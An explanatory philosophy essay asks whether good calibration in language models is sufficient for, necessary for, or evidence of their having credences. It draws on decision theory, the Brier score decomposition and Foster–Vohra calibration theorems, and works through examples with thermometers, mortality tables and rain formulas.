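# Does calibration show that language models have credences?

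## What are credence and calibration, and why are they linked?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Philosophers usually write it as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Some large language models are well calibrated on some tasks, and some people take this as a sign that the models have credences, much as humans do. Others take poor calibration as a sign that they have none. Whether either inference is sound depends on how credence and calibration are related.

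### Credence

In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum describes a summer day when he is more confident than not that he will go to his office the next day. He has no courses to teach, and he may wake up and decide not to go. He is far from certain that he will go and does not yet believe it, but he would put his confidence somewhere above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Having a credence of 0.7 in rain is different from believing that the probability of rain is 0.7. Titelbaum points out that children can be more confident of one thing than another before they have any concept of probability. Most theorists now treat the number as a feature of the attitude, not as part of what the person believes. So a person can have a credence without ever stating a probability, and can state a probability without having the matching credence, for instance by repeating a forecast.

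Most philosophers who work with credences hold that a rational person's credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1. Because coherence concerns only how credences fit together, it doesn't guarantee calibration, which concerns how they fit the world. A forecaster in a desert who gives 90% to rain and 10% to no rain every morning is coherent but badly miscalibrated.

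People have long disagreed about what a credence is. On the mentalist reading, it is a real psychological state that, together with a person's desires, helps to cause what she does. For example, she takes an umbrella because she is fairly confident it will rain and wants to stay dry. On the behaviourist reading, a credence is a number that an observer infers from a person's choices, and it need not correspond to anything in her head. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), philosophers typically adopt the mentalist reading and economists the behaviourist one.

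In the simplest behaviourist account, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the rate at which she would bet on it. If she would pay up to $80, and no more, for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.8. The definition works poorly for people whose bets change from day to day. It also fails for a person described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, who so loathes the anxiety of betting that she refuses even a cheap bet on something she is very confident about. Other behaviourists derive credences from the whole pattern of a person's preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of credences represents her as choosing whatever has the highest expected value for her. Eriksson and Hajek argue in *What are degrees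 of belief?* that the leading accounts based on bets and preferences all fail, and that philosophers should take the notion of a degree of belief as primitive.

Mentalists accept that credences affect betting but treat this as one of their many effects. Many mentalists are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in the system that has it. A credence in rain, for example, rises at the sight of dark clouds and affects plans, remarks, bets and other credences. To decide whether a machine has credences, a behaviourist needs to know whether its choices fit the right pattern, while a mentalist needs to know whether some state inside it has the functional role of a credence. Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that researchers who attribute credences to language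 models generally use the word in the mentalist sense.

### Calibration

Suppose that someone answers 200 quiz questions, says how confident she is of each answer, and uses only two figures, 90% and 60%. Her results might look like this:

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Her 60% answers are right exactly 60% of the time. Her 90% answers are slightly overconfident because fewer than 90% of them are right. If 95 of them had been right, they would have been underconfident. Overconfidence and underconfidence are both forms of miscalibration.

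A reliability diagram is a plot of such a table. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis shows the share of answers that were right, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. In this table, the point for the 60% answers lies on the diagonal and the point for the 90% answers lies a little below it. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Real forecasters use many different figures, some of them only once, so researchers usually sort the predictions into bins first (80% to 90%, say) and plot one point for each bin.

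Chance also moves the points. If each of the 90% answers had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the rest, 85 or fewer out of 100 would still be right about 7% of the time. The gap in the table is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, but the same gap over 10,000 answers would be very strong evidence.

Credence is linked to frequency because a person's credences commit her to expecting a certain number of claims to be true. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0, someone with credence 0.9 in a claim expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If she has credence 0.9 in each of 100 claims, the laws of probability fix her expected number of true claims at 90, whether or not the claims depend on one another. Counting the true claims then shows how far off that expectation was. One tradition in the theory of credence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces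 to Richard Jeffrey, treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value in this sense.

Frequencies can also guide credences. If all a person knows is that 70% of days like today bring rain, 0.7 looks like the right credence in rain today. But a single event belongs to many classes, as Titelbaum notes. His going to the office tomorrow is a case of choosing on a summer day and also of choosing on a Tuesday, and the frequencies in the two classes may differ. Calibration also depends on how predictions are grouped. A single answer given with 90% probability is either right or wrong, so calibration can only be measured over a group of answers, and a forecaster who looks calibrated over one group may look overconfident over another.

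### How a language model produces probabilities

A language model is a neural network: a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer in the light of the surrounding tokens. At the end it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then converts the scores into token probabilities, that is, the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token:

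p(k) = exp(x(k) / T) / Σ exp(x(j) / T)

Here x(k) is the score of token k, the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature, which the user can often change. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.27, and at T = 0.5 they are 0.98 and 0.02. Changing T widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities but keeps the tokens in the same order.

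To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Keeling and Street give the example of asking who directed the film *Fight Club*, which a model may answer with "David" and then "Fincher". The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "David" has probability 0.6, and "Fincher" has probability 0.95 after "David", then "David Fincher" has probability 0.57. But the model may also give "Fincher" a probability of, say, 0.25 as the first token. Both wordings name the same man, so together they give the answer a probability of 0.82, which is not one of the token probabilities.

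Developers set the parameters by training. The network receives a stretch of text and computes probabilities for the next token, and a loss function scores these against the token that actually came next. The standard choice is log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token:

log loss = −ln p

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, the log loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69 and at 0.01 it is 4.61, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. An algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities.

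This training produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as good at continuing text plausibly but unable to follow instructions or hold a conversation reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train the base model further on selected examples of prompts and good responses, then use human rankings of its responses to make it favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Because post-training no longer aims only at predicting the next piece of text, the resulting model's probabilities can differ a good deal from those of the base model.

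### Where researchers look for a model's confidence

To measure a model's confidence in a statement, such as that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, researchers can ask the model whether it is true or false and take the probability of the token "True". They can also ask a question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 separate trials, its confidence in that answer counts as about 95%. A third method is to ask the model how sure it is and record the figure it gives, which is called its verbal confidence. Each method yields a number between 0 and 1 that can go in the left-hand column of a calibration table, but the three numbers may differ for the same model and question.

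Reports of the results often describe models in terms from human psychology. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study, with its plan fixed in advance, and concluded that current models are, "like people, too sure they are right". They measured the gap between the models' average confidence and average accuracy. Whether the models are also in a state of being too sure, as a person can be, is a separate question.

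### Sufficient, necessary, or evidence

There are three claims that someone might have in mind in connecting a model's calibration with its having credences, and they need different arguments.

Calibration is sufficient for credence if everything that is well calibrated has credences. A single well-calibrated thing without credences would refute this claim. Calibration is necessary for credence if everything that has credences is well calibrated, which a single badly calibrated person with credences would refute. Neither claim implies the other. Testing either one requires a standard for "well calibrated", because calibration comes in degrees and varies with the subject. For example, the same person may be well calibrated about the weather and badly calibrated about her own exam results.

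Calibration is evidence of credence if learning that a system is well calibrated should make us more confident, even if only slightly, that it has credences. This could be true even if calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for having credences. For example, a cough is evidence of flu, although many people with a cough don't have flu and some people with flu don't have a cough.

Probability theory makes the evidential claim exact. Let H be the hypothesis that a system has credences and E the observation that it is well calibrated. Then E supports H if the probability of H given E is higher than the probability of H before, and this is so exactly when

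P(E | H) > P(E | not-H),

that is, when good calibration is likelier in a system with credences than in a system without them. The size of the effect follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that someone starts with a probability of 0.2 that a certain model has credences. She thinks the model would be well calibrated with probability 0.6 if it had them and 0.3 if it did not. On learning that it is well calibrated, she should raise her probability that it has credences to 0.33, which still leaves the hypothesis more likely false than true. If she instead thinks the model would be well calibrated with probability 0.6 either way, she should stay at 0.2. An argument from calibration to credences therefore has to show that a system without credences would be less likely to be calibrated than a system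 with them, as well as that a system with them would probably be calibrated.

By the same inequality, if finding that a model is well calibrated raises the probability of H, finding that it is not must lower that probability. With the first set of figures, the latter finding should take her from 0.2 to 0.125. It is therefore inconsistent to count good calibration as evidence for credences and treat its absence as neutral, although the two effects can differ in size.

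## If thermometers and mortality tables can be accurate without believing anything, is calibration enough?

The obvious candidates for a well-calibrated thing without credences are instruments and statistical tables, and they supply the following objection to the claim that calibration is sufficient for credence:

1. Some instruments and tables yield well-calibrated probabilities.
2. Those instruments and tables have no credences.
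3. Therefore, calibration is not sufficient for credence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks calibration is enough for having credences has to reject premise 1 or premise 2. Whether premise 1 is true depends on the instrument or table.

### A thermometer, a mortality table and a rain formula

A thermometer shows a temperature, not a probability. A technician calibrates it by comparing its readings with those of a more accurate instrument and correcting the difference. "Calibrated" here means that the readings are right, which is not what it means for a forecaster.

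To get a probability from a thermometer, you also need its error distribution, which describes how often its readings are off by a given amount. Suppose the errors are normally distributed (bell-shaped) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the thermometer reads 20.0°C. If all temperatures near 20°C were about equally likely beforehand, there is a 68% probability that the true temperature is between 19.5°C and 20.5°C. This probability is calibrated, because over many such readings the true temperature will be within half a degree of the reading about 68% of the time. But a person calculated the probability, using the thermometer only for the reading.

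Calibration in one sense does not guarantee calibration in the other. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is badly calibrated as an instrument, but someone who knows this can subtract two degrees and get well-calibrated probabilities. Another thermometer might be right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 1.0°C. Someone who thinks the standard deviation is 0.5°C will be overconfident, because the true temperature will be within half a degree of the reading only 38% of the time.

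An actuary's mortality table gives, for each age, the probability that a person of that age will die before their next birthday. In the simplest case, the actuary divides the number of people who died at that age by the number who reached it. If 100,000 people reached 70 and 2,000 of them died before 71, the entry for 70 is 0.02. If an insurer then covers 50,000 seventy-year-olds from the same population, and death rates hold steady, about 1,000 of them will die within the year. The table's probabilities are then calibrated in the same sense as a weather forecaster's.

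Weather services provide another example. They simulate the atmosphere with a computer model based on physics, which yields quantities such as humidity, wind and pressure for a given place and hour. Meteorologists collect years of these simulations along with records of whether it rained, and fit a regression, a formula that turns the model's variables into a probability of rain. They call the method model output statistics. A toy version with one variable, the relative humidity h in percent, might be:

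p(rain) = 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 0.1h))

This formula gives rain a probability of 0.12 at 60% humidity, 0.50 at 80% and 0.73 at 90%. Fitting the regression means choosing the numbers 8 and 0.1 so that the probabilities match the past record as closely as possible. As long as the climate and the computer model stay much the same, it will rain on about 73% of the days to which the formula gives 0.73. The formula also gives humid days a higher probability than dry ones, unlike a base-rate forecaster, which gives every day the overall frequency of rain.

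The thermometer is therefore a poor example, because it is calibrated only in the technician's sense and premise 1 requires the forecaster's sense. The objection holds without it, since the mortality table and the rain formula both make premise 1 true. A defender of sufficiency could restrict the claim to systems that respond to input. That would exclude a printed mortality table but not the rain formula, so the defender would still have to dispute premise 2.

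### Minimal beliefs for simple devices

Some writers think that even simple devices can have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) says that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and can have the goal that the room be OK. It has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy grants that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he thinks such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves.

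McCarthy's view gives little support for ascribing beliefs to a mortality table. He prefers the most economical ascription that accounts for a thing's behaviour and changes of state, so he ascribes no beliefs to stones, and a printed table does as little as a stone. He does tentatively suggest that a trip-planning program might have to ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books, as a way to treat information that the program can look up.

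The rain formula has a better claim, because its output changes with the weather. But McCarthy's thermostat has only all-or-nothing beliefs, and credences come in degrees. To have a reason for ascribing degrees, we'd want behaviour that depends on them. Suppose that an engineer connects the formula to a device that waters a field. Watering costs $100, and the crop loses $1,000 in value if the field gets neither rain nor watering. The device waters when the expected loss from leaving the field dry is more than $100:

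(1 − p) × 1,000 > 100

At p = 0.7 the expected loss is $300, so the device waters. If the crop is worth less and the loss would be only $200, the expected loss is $60 and the device doesn't water. Ascribing a credence of 0.7 in rain to the device would help explain both results. The formula on its own produces no comparable behavior.

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) offers a more general reason to attribute beliefs liberally. His "intentional strategy" is to try to predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act accordingly. In his view, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy even works a little for a thermostat, which he describes as a degenerate case.

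Dennett doesn't count everything as a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that, and we picked the beliefs and desires to fit. The same is true of a mortality table. The rain formula is harder to exclude. We can predict its output by doing the arithmetic, but Dennett wouldn't count that against it. He argues that Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone would still miss a real pattern if they did not see us as having beliefs and desires.

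*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition, that attributing beliefs and desires must unite behaviours that no other single explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only these behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some explains them together. The rain formula fails this condition because one line of arithmetic covers everything it does.

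Even if McCarthy and Dennett are right, their arguments give little support to the idea that calibration shows credences. Suppose a programmer changes the 8 in the formula to a 6. The formula now gives rain a probability of 0.88 at 80% humidity, when it actually rains on only half of such days. Its output still varies with the weather in the same orderly way, so any reason to ascribe beliefs to it remains. The liberal view would therefore give the formula credences whether or not it was calibrated. These would be credences only in the sense that a thermostat has beliefs, which is much less than people usually want. According to Keeling and Street, researchers who attribute credences to language models mean the same kind of mental state that humans have, not a merely similar one, which Keeling and Street call a "schmedence".

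### Credences in the designer or the user

Another reply to the objection is that there is a credence behind every calibrated probability, but it belongs to a person. This is clearly right about the thermometer, where the person who combines the reading with the error distribution becomes 68% confident. It is often right about the mortality table too. An actuary who trusts the table and knows only that a client is 70 will have a credence of 0.02 that the client will die within the year.

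It is less plausible that someone has a matching credence for every figure the rain formula produces. A weather service may run the formula every few hours for thousands of places, and often nobody will look at the result for a particular village. If tonight's figure for the village is 0.37, perhaps nobody has a credence of 0.37 that it will rain there tonight. The meteorologists who fitted the formula can be confident that its figures are about right overall without having any opinion about the village. So a probability can be calibrated without anyone having a matching credence.

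Placing the credence in the designer or user concedes the objection's conclusion, because the calibrated thing is then not the thing with the credence. It would also be an odd account of language models, whose developers have no opinion on most of the questions the models answer.

### What a state does in the system

If calibration doesn't give the table or the formula a credence, something else must be missing. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes carrying information from believing. A signal carries the information that p if the probability of p is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but below 1 given that knowledge alone. A working thermometer that reads 72°F carries the information that the room is at 72°F, because it would not read 72°F otherwise. It carries no information about a different room that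 happens to be at the same temperature.

For Dretske, this information exists whether or not anyone uses it. He thinks believing takes more, because a belief is an inner structure, presumably a neural one, that has acquired through learning the role of carrying a certain kind of information. The belief is false when the structure occurs but fails to perform that role.

Dretske's account needs adapting before it applies to credences, because he requires a signal to give a claim a probability of exactly 1 for it to carry the information that the claim is true. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that gave each of two independent claims a probability of 0.91 would carry the information that each was true but not that both were, because 0.91 × 0.91 is about 0.83. Under Dretske's requirement, an output of 0.7 from the rain formula cannot carry the information that it will rain. At most, it carries the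 information that today is one of a class of days, 70% of which are rainy. On an adapted account, a credence might be an inner state that has acquired the role of tracking such chances.

According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske holds that the function of a belief is to indicate the presence of conditions that lead to a certain behaviour if the right motivational state, roughly a desire, is also present. On this account, a belief must steer behaviour because of what it indicates.

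The clerk who consults a mortality table decides what to do, and the table itself controls nothing. The rain formula meets about half of the requirement. Its output depends on humidity because humidity accompanied rain in past records, which is a little like learning. But the output only appears on a screen and controls nothing in the system that produced it. If an engineer connects the formula to the watering device, the output controls the device because of what it indicates, but the engineer arranged this and the device did not learn it. A device that had learned by trial and error to water less when the figure was high would come closer to what Dretske has in mind.

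Connecting the device doesn't change the probabilities or their calibration, but the combined system more plausibly has a credence in rain than the formula alone does. If Dretske is right that how a state is used matters, two systems can be equally well calibrated even if only one has a credence.

### A lookup table for every question

An example from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, suggests that a system could be calibrated about every subject and still have no credences. Someone who thinks calibration is enough might otherwise blame the small scope of the mortality table and the formula, since the table covers only deaths and the formula only rain.

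Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine stores this list. Each time the user types a sentence, it finds the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and prints the next sentence in it. Its replies are sensible whatever the user types. Yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

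Suppose a team of well-calibrated forecasters writes down a probability for every statement that anyone could type in an hour, and a machine looks up the entry for whatever the user types. The machine will be calibrated on every subject. But it works like a mortality table, only much larger, and size alone gives us no reason to think it is confident of anything.

Block compares his machine with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his play isn't evidence of his own skill. Block allows, though, that a machine would show intelligence of its own if engineers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. The rain formula already differs from the giant table in this respect, because nobody thought of its probabilities before it produced them.

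One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, since by his own rough estimate it would need 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly. The same reply applies to the sufficiency claim if that claim is about what credence is. If it is only about systems that people might actually build, Block's machine is irrelevant, and the defender has to deal with the rain formula.

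A behaviourist might accept that the giant table has credences. Someone who objects to the table's size could compromise by requiring a system to produce the right answers without searching through an enormous number of stored cases. Block considers a similar amendment for intelligence and points out that it gives up behaviourism, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system.

A language model cannot be a table of this kind, because no network could store anything like 10^1500 conversations in its parameters. It might still reproduce other people's credences less literally. Keeling and Street quote the AI researcher Stephanie Lin and her colleagues, who say that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". If imitation can produce calibration without credences, then P(E | not-H), the probability that a system without credences would be well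 calibrated, may be quite high for a model trained on human writing.

### What a language model may have that a table lacks

Language models may differ from tables in the range of propositions they give probabilities to. Dennett points out that a thermostat attached to different equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature in particular. Similarly, a bank could feed its own data into a formula of the same shape as the rain formula and read the result as the probability that a borrower will default. Dennett argues that fewer such reinterpretations fit as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, though he sees "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

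A language model gives probabilities to claims about films, chemistry and law, many of which are logically related. The rain formula's probabilities for rain and no rain sum to 1 by construction. When researchers give a model a claim and then its negation, its two probabilities for "True" don't have to sum to 1, so finding that they do would be informative in a way that the formula's coherence isn't.

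Tables and simple formulas also can't take most new evidence into account. The mortality table gives the same 0.02 for a seventy-year-old whose doctor has just found advanced cancer. The toy rain formula uses only humidity, so a report that it is already raining doesn't change its output. A person's credence can respond to almost any relevant evidence. A language model accepts any text as input, so a user can tell it about the diagnosis, and its probabilities may change. Researchers have to test whether they change in the right direction and by about the right amount.

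As for use, the token probabilities do affect what a language model writes, through the program that draws its tokens. But a person does not use a credence as the odds for a random draw. Suppose that a model gives "True" a probability of 0.75 for each of many statements, of which 75% are in fact true. If the program draws "True" three times in four, regardless of which statements are true, its answers will be right with probability

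0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

Someone with a credence of 0.75 in each statement who wanted to be right would answer "True" every time, and would be right 75% of the time.

A better candidate for a credence would be a state inside the network that influences what the model does next, such as whether it hedges, declines to answer or checks its work. Keeling and Street report that researchers have trained small additional networks, called probes, to predict from a model's inner activity whether the statement it is processing is true, and that the probes do better than chance. The model therefore contains information about truth, in a looser sense than Dretske's, as a thermometer contains information about temperature. The probes' success doesn't show that the model uses this information or that the state is a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could do equally well by detecting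 desires whose strength happened to be correlated with truth.

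## How little must a forecaster know to be calibrated?

The rain formula is calibrated because it draws on years of weather records. A forecaster can know much less and still be calibrated, as a small example shows.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives a 60% chance on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days B gives a 10% chance, and it rains on 6 of them. Forecaster C divides the days as B does, but says 80% where B says 60% and 0% where B says 10%.

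A is a base-rate forecaster, so she needs to know only how often it rains. She is perfectly calibrated because it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance. B is also perfectly calibrated. C is not, because it rains on only 60% of the days when he forecasts 80%, and on six of the days when he forecasts 0%. But unlike A, C can tell likely wet days from likely dry ones.

### What calibration leaves out

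The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives C credit for this. Count a wet day as 1 and a dry day as 0. The score is the average over all days of

(forecast − outcome)²

so lower is better. When A says 30%, she scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't, and her average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. B's average is 0.15 and C's is 0.172. The miscalibrated C therefore beats the perfectly calibrated A.

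Like log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. On a day with a true 60% chance of rain, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.28.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three terms. Put all the days with the same forecast into one group. For group k, let n(k) be the number of days, p(k) the forecast and f(k) the share of days that were wet. Let N be the total number of days and f the overall share that were wet. Then

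Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n(k)/N) × (p(k) − f(k))²

resolution = Σ (n(k)/N) × (f(k) − f)²

uncertainty = f × (1 − f)

The reliability term is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, so a high value is bad, despite the name, and 0 means perfect calibration. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency, so a high value is good and a base-rate forecaster always gets 0. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, and is highest when half the days are wet.

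For C, the reliability term is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.022, and the resolution is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 60%, 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 80%, 0% | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

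C's 80% days illustrate why the terms add up. His average squared error on them is the squared gap, 0.2² = 0.04, plus the variance of the weather among those days, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Over all 100 days the variance is 0.21. Sorting the days into C's two groups reduces the average variance within the groups to 0.15, and this reduction of 0.06 is the resolution.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses the same terms as differences between scores. Reliability is the score of the forecasts as issued minus their score after correction, and resolution is the score of a base-rate forecaster minus the corrected score. Correcting C gives B, and A is the base-rate forecaster, so C's reliability is 0.172 − 0.15 = 0.022 and its resolution is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06.

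The game theorists Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart conclude in *Calibeating* (2022) that testers should judge experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, because an expert's knowledge of the weather shows in how she sorts the days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) describes a related complaint from some philosophers, that a credence can become less calibrated as it moves closer to the truth. If A had said 60% on a single day that turned out wet, that forecast would have been closer to the truth, but she would no longer have been calibrated.

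C doesn't beat A under every measure. Foster and Hart prove in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) that a score based on any proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a part that depends only on the sorting, but they exclude log loss from some of their results because it can be infinite. C's log loss is infinite because he said 0% on six days when it rained. If he had said 1% instead, his log loss would be 0.59, compared with 0.61 for A and 0.46 for B.

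The ranking also depends on what the forecasts are used for. Suppose a field loses $200 on a day with neither rain nor watering, and the device waters it for $100 whenever the expected loss from not watering is higher than that. A's forecasts always give an expected loss of $140, so the device waters every day and spends $10,000. B's and C's forecasts both lead it to water on 60 days and skip the other 40, 16 of which turn out dry. The total is $6,000 for watering plus $3,200 in losses, or $9,200, so C's exaggeration does no harm here.

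Now suppose the loss is $300. B's 60% implies an expected loss of $120, so the device waters every day and spends $10,000, as it does with A. C's 80% implies an expected loss of $60, so the device does not water on those 40 days, and the total is $6,000 + $4,800 = $10,800, which is $800 more than with A. Foster and Hart prove that the avoidable loss from taking forecasts at face value, which they call regret, equals the calibration part of the score that the decision defines. A's forecasts never cause regret, but in this example they never help the device save money either.

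### Calibration without any knowledge of the weather

A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day must at least know that it rains on 30% of days to be calibrated. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even this. In their game against Nature, the forecaster announces a probability of rain each day and then learns whether it rained. He knows nothing about what produces the weather, and Nature may be choosing it to make his forecasts miscalibrated.

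A forecaster who always follows a fixed rule loses this game. As Belot explains in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Nature can make each day wet if the forecast is below 50% and dry otherwise. All the days with low forecasts are then wet and all the days with high forecasts are dry, so every forecast is off by at least 50 points. Foster and Vohra therefore let the forecaster randomise, drawing each day's forecast from several possibilities with odds he has chosen. Nature may know the odds but must settle the weather before seeing the draw. Foster and Vohra proved that some way of choosing the odds makes the forecaster calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

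*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022) reports that several journals rejected the result without review because they thought it could not be true. Hart's own short proof has two steps.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows Nature's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day he can work out the true probability of rain, given everything that has happened so far, and announce it rounded to the nearest 10%. On days when he announces 70%, the true probability is between 65% and 75%, so over enough such days it will almost certainly rain on 60% to 80% of them. Thus for each strategy Nature might use, the forecaster has a reply that leaves him roughly calibrated.

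The forecaster doesn't know Nature's strategy, but John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that he doesn't need to. Suppose two players each have finitely many options and may randomise among them. The theorem implies that if one player has a reply to every strategy of the other that secures a certain result, he also has a single strategy that secures it against all of them. The forecaster therefore has one randomised strategy that leaves him roughly calibrated whatever the weather. Hart notes that inferring a single strategy from separate replies would be a fallacy in ordinary logic, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of every child. The inference works here because the options are finite and the players can randomise.

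Hart's proof doesn't construct the strategy, but Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2022) does, by choosing forecasts so that today's error tends to cancel past errors. Suppose the forecaster's 40% days have so far included three more wet days than he predicted, and his 50% days three fewer. He tosses a coin to choose between saying 40% and saying 50%. Depending on which he says, rain either adds 0.6 to the excess on his 40% days or takes 0.5 off the shortfall on his 50% days. A dry day either takes 0.4 off the excess or adds 0.5 to the shortfall. Whether or not it rains, his total error grows by only 0.05 on average. With forecasts of 49% and 50%, it would grow by 0.005. He can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts, or else a forecast with no error so far, because his 0% days can only be too wet and his 100% days can only be too dry.

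Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", since the forecaster makes no real prediction about tomorrow. That makes him a harder case than the mortality table for anyone who thinks calibration is sufficient for credence. As a person, he surely has credences about many things. But when he says 40% because a coin came up heads, 0.4 isn't his credence in rain, since he had just as much reason to say 50%.

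The theorem's guarantee takes a long time to become useful, which limits how far it applies to real forecasters. Hart shows that the expected average gap between forecast and frequency is at most 1/N after N³ days. The bound falls to ten percentage points after 1,000 days and to one point after a million days, or more than 2,700 years.

The forecaster also has to learn the outcomes as he goes. Suppose he never learns them and his forecasts average m. If it rains every day, they are too low by 1 − m on average, and if it never rains, they are too high by m. At least one of these errors must be 50 percentage points or more. A language model answering a list of test questions usually isn't told which answers were right, so it can't become calibrated by adjusting its probabilities to its past results. Unless it is lucky, it will be calibrated only if its probabilities already reflect something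 like A's knowledge of how often claims of that kind are true.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A tester could be stricter with the ignorant forecaster by checking his calibration separately on even-numbered days, on days that follow rain, and so on. Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) reports that a forecaster can still stay calibrated under any countable list of such rules for choosing days, even one that includes every rule a computer could apply.

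Tests of things other than calibration can also be passed without knowing anything about the weather. The economist Alvaro Sandroni considered any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and is very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In 2003 he proved that for every such test, there is a randomised strategy that requires knowledge only of the test and is just as likely to pass, whatever the weather. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. Foster and Vohra suggest that the deeper reason is that Nature gains nothing by randomising. Picking at random among several probability distributions over the weather just produces another distribution, which the forecaster could use to forecast.

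Some tests do catch an ignorant forecaster, but each relaxes one of Sandroni's conditions or adds something to the test. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a test that ignorant forecasters can't pass has to use predictions contingent on data that the tester has not yet observed. The forecaster must say in advance what he would forecast after each possible run of weather, including runs that never happen. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test of this kind. A human expert would find it hard to supply all these forecasts, but a language model could supply many of them, since researchers can describe any run of events to it and read off its probabilities.

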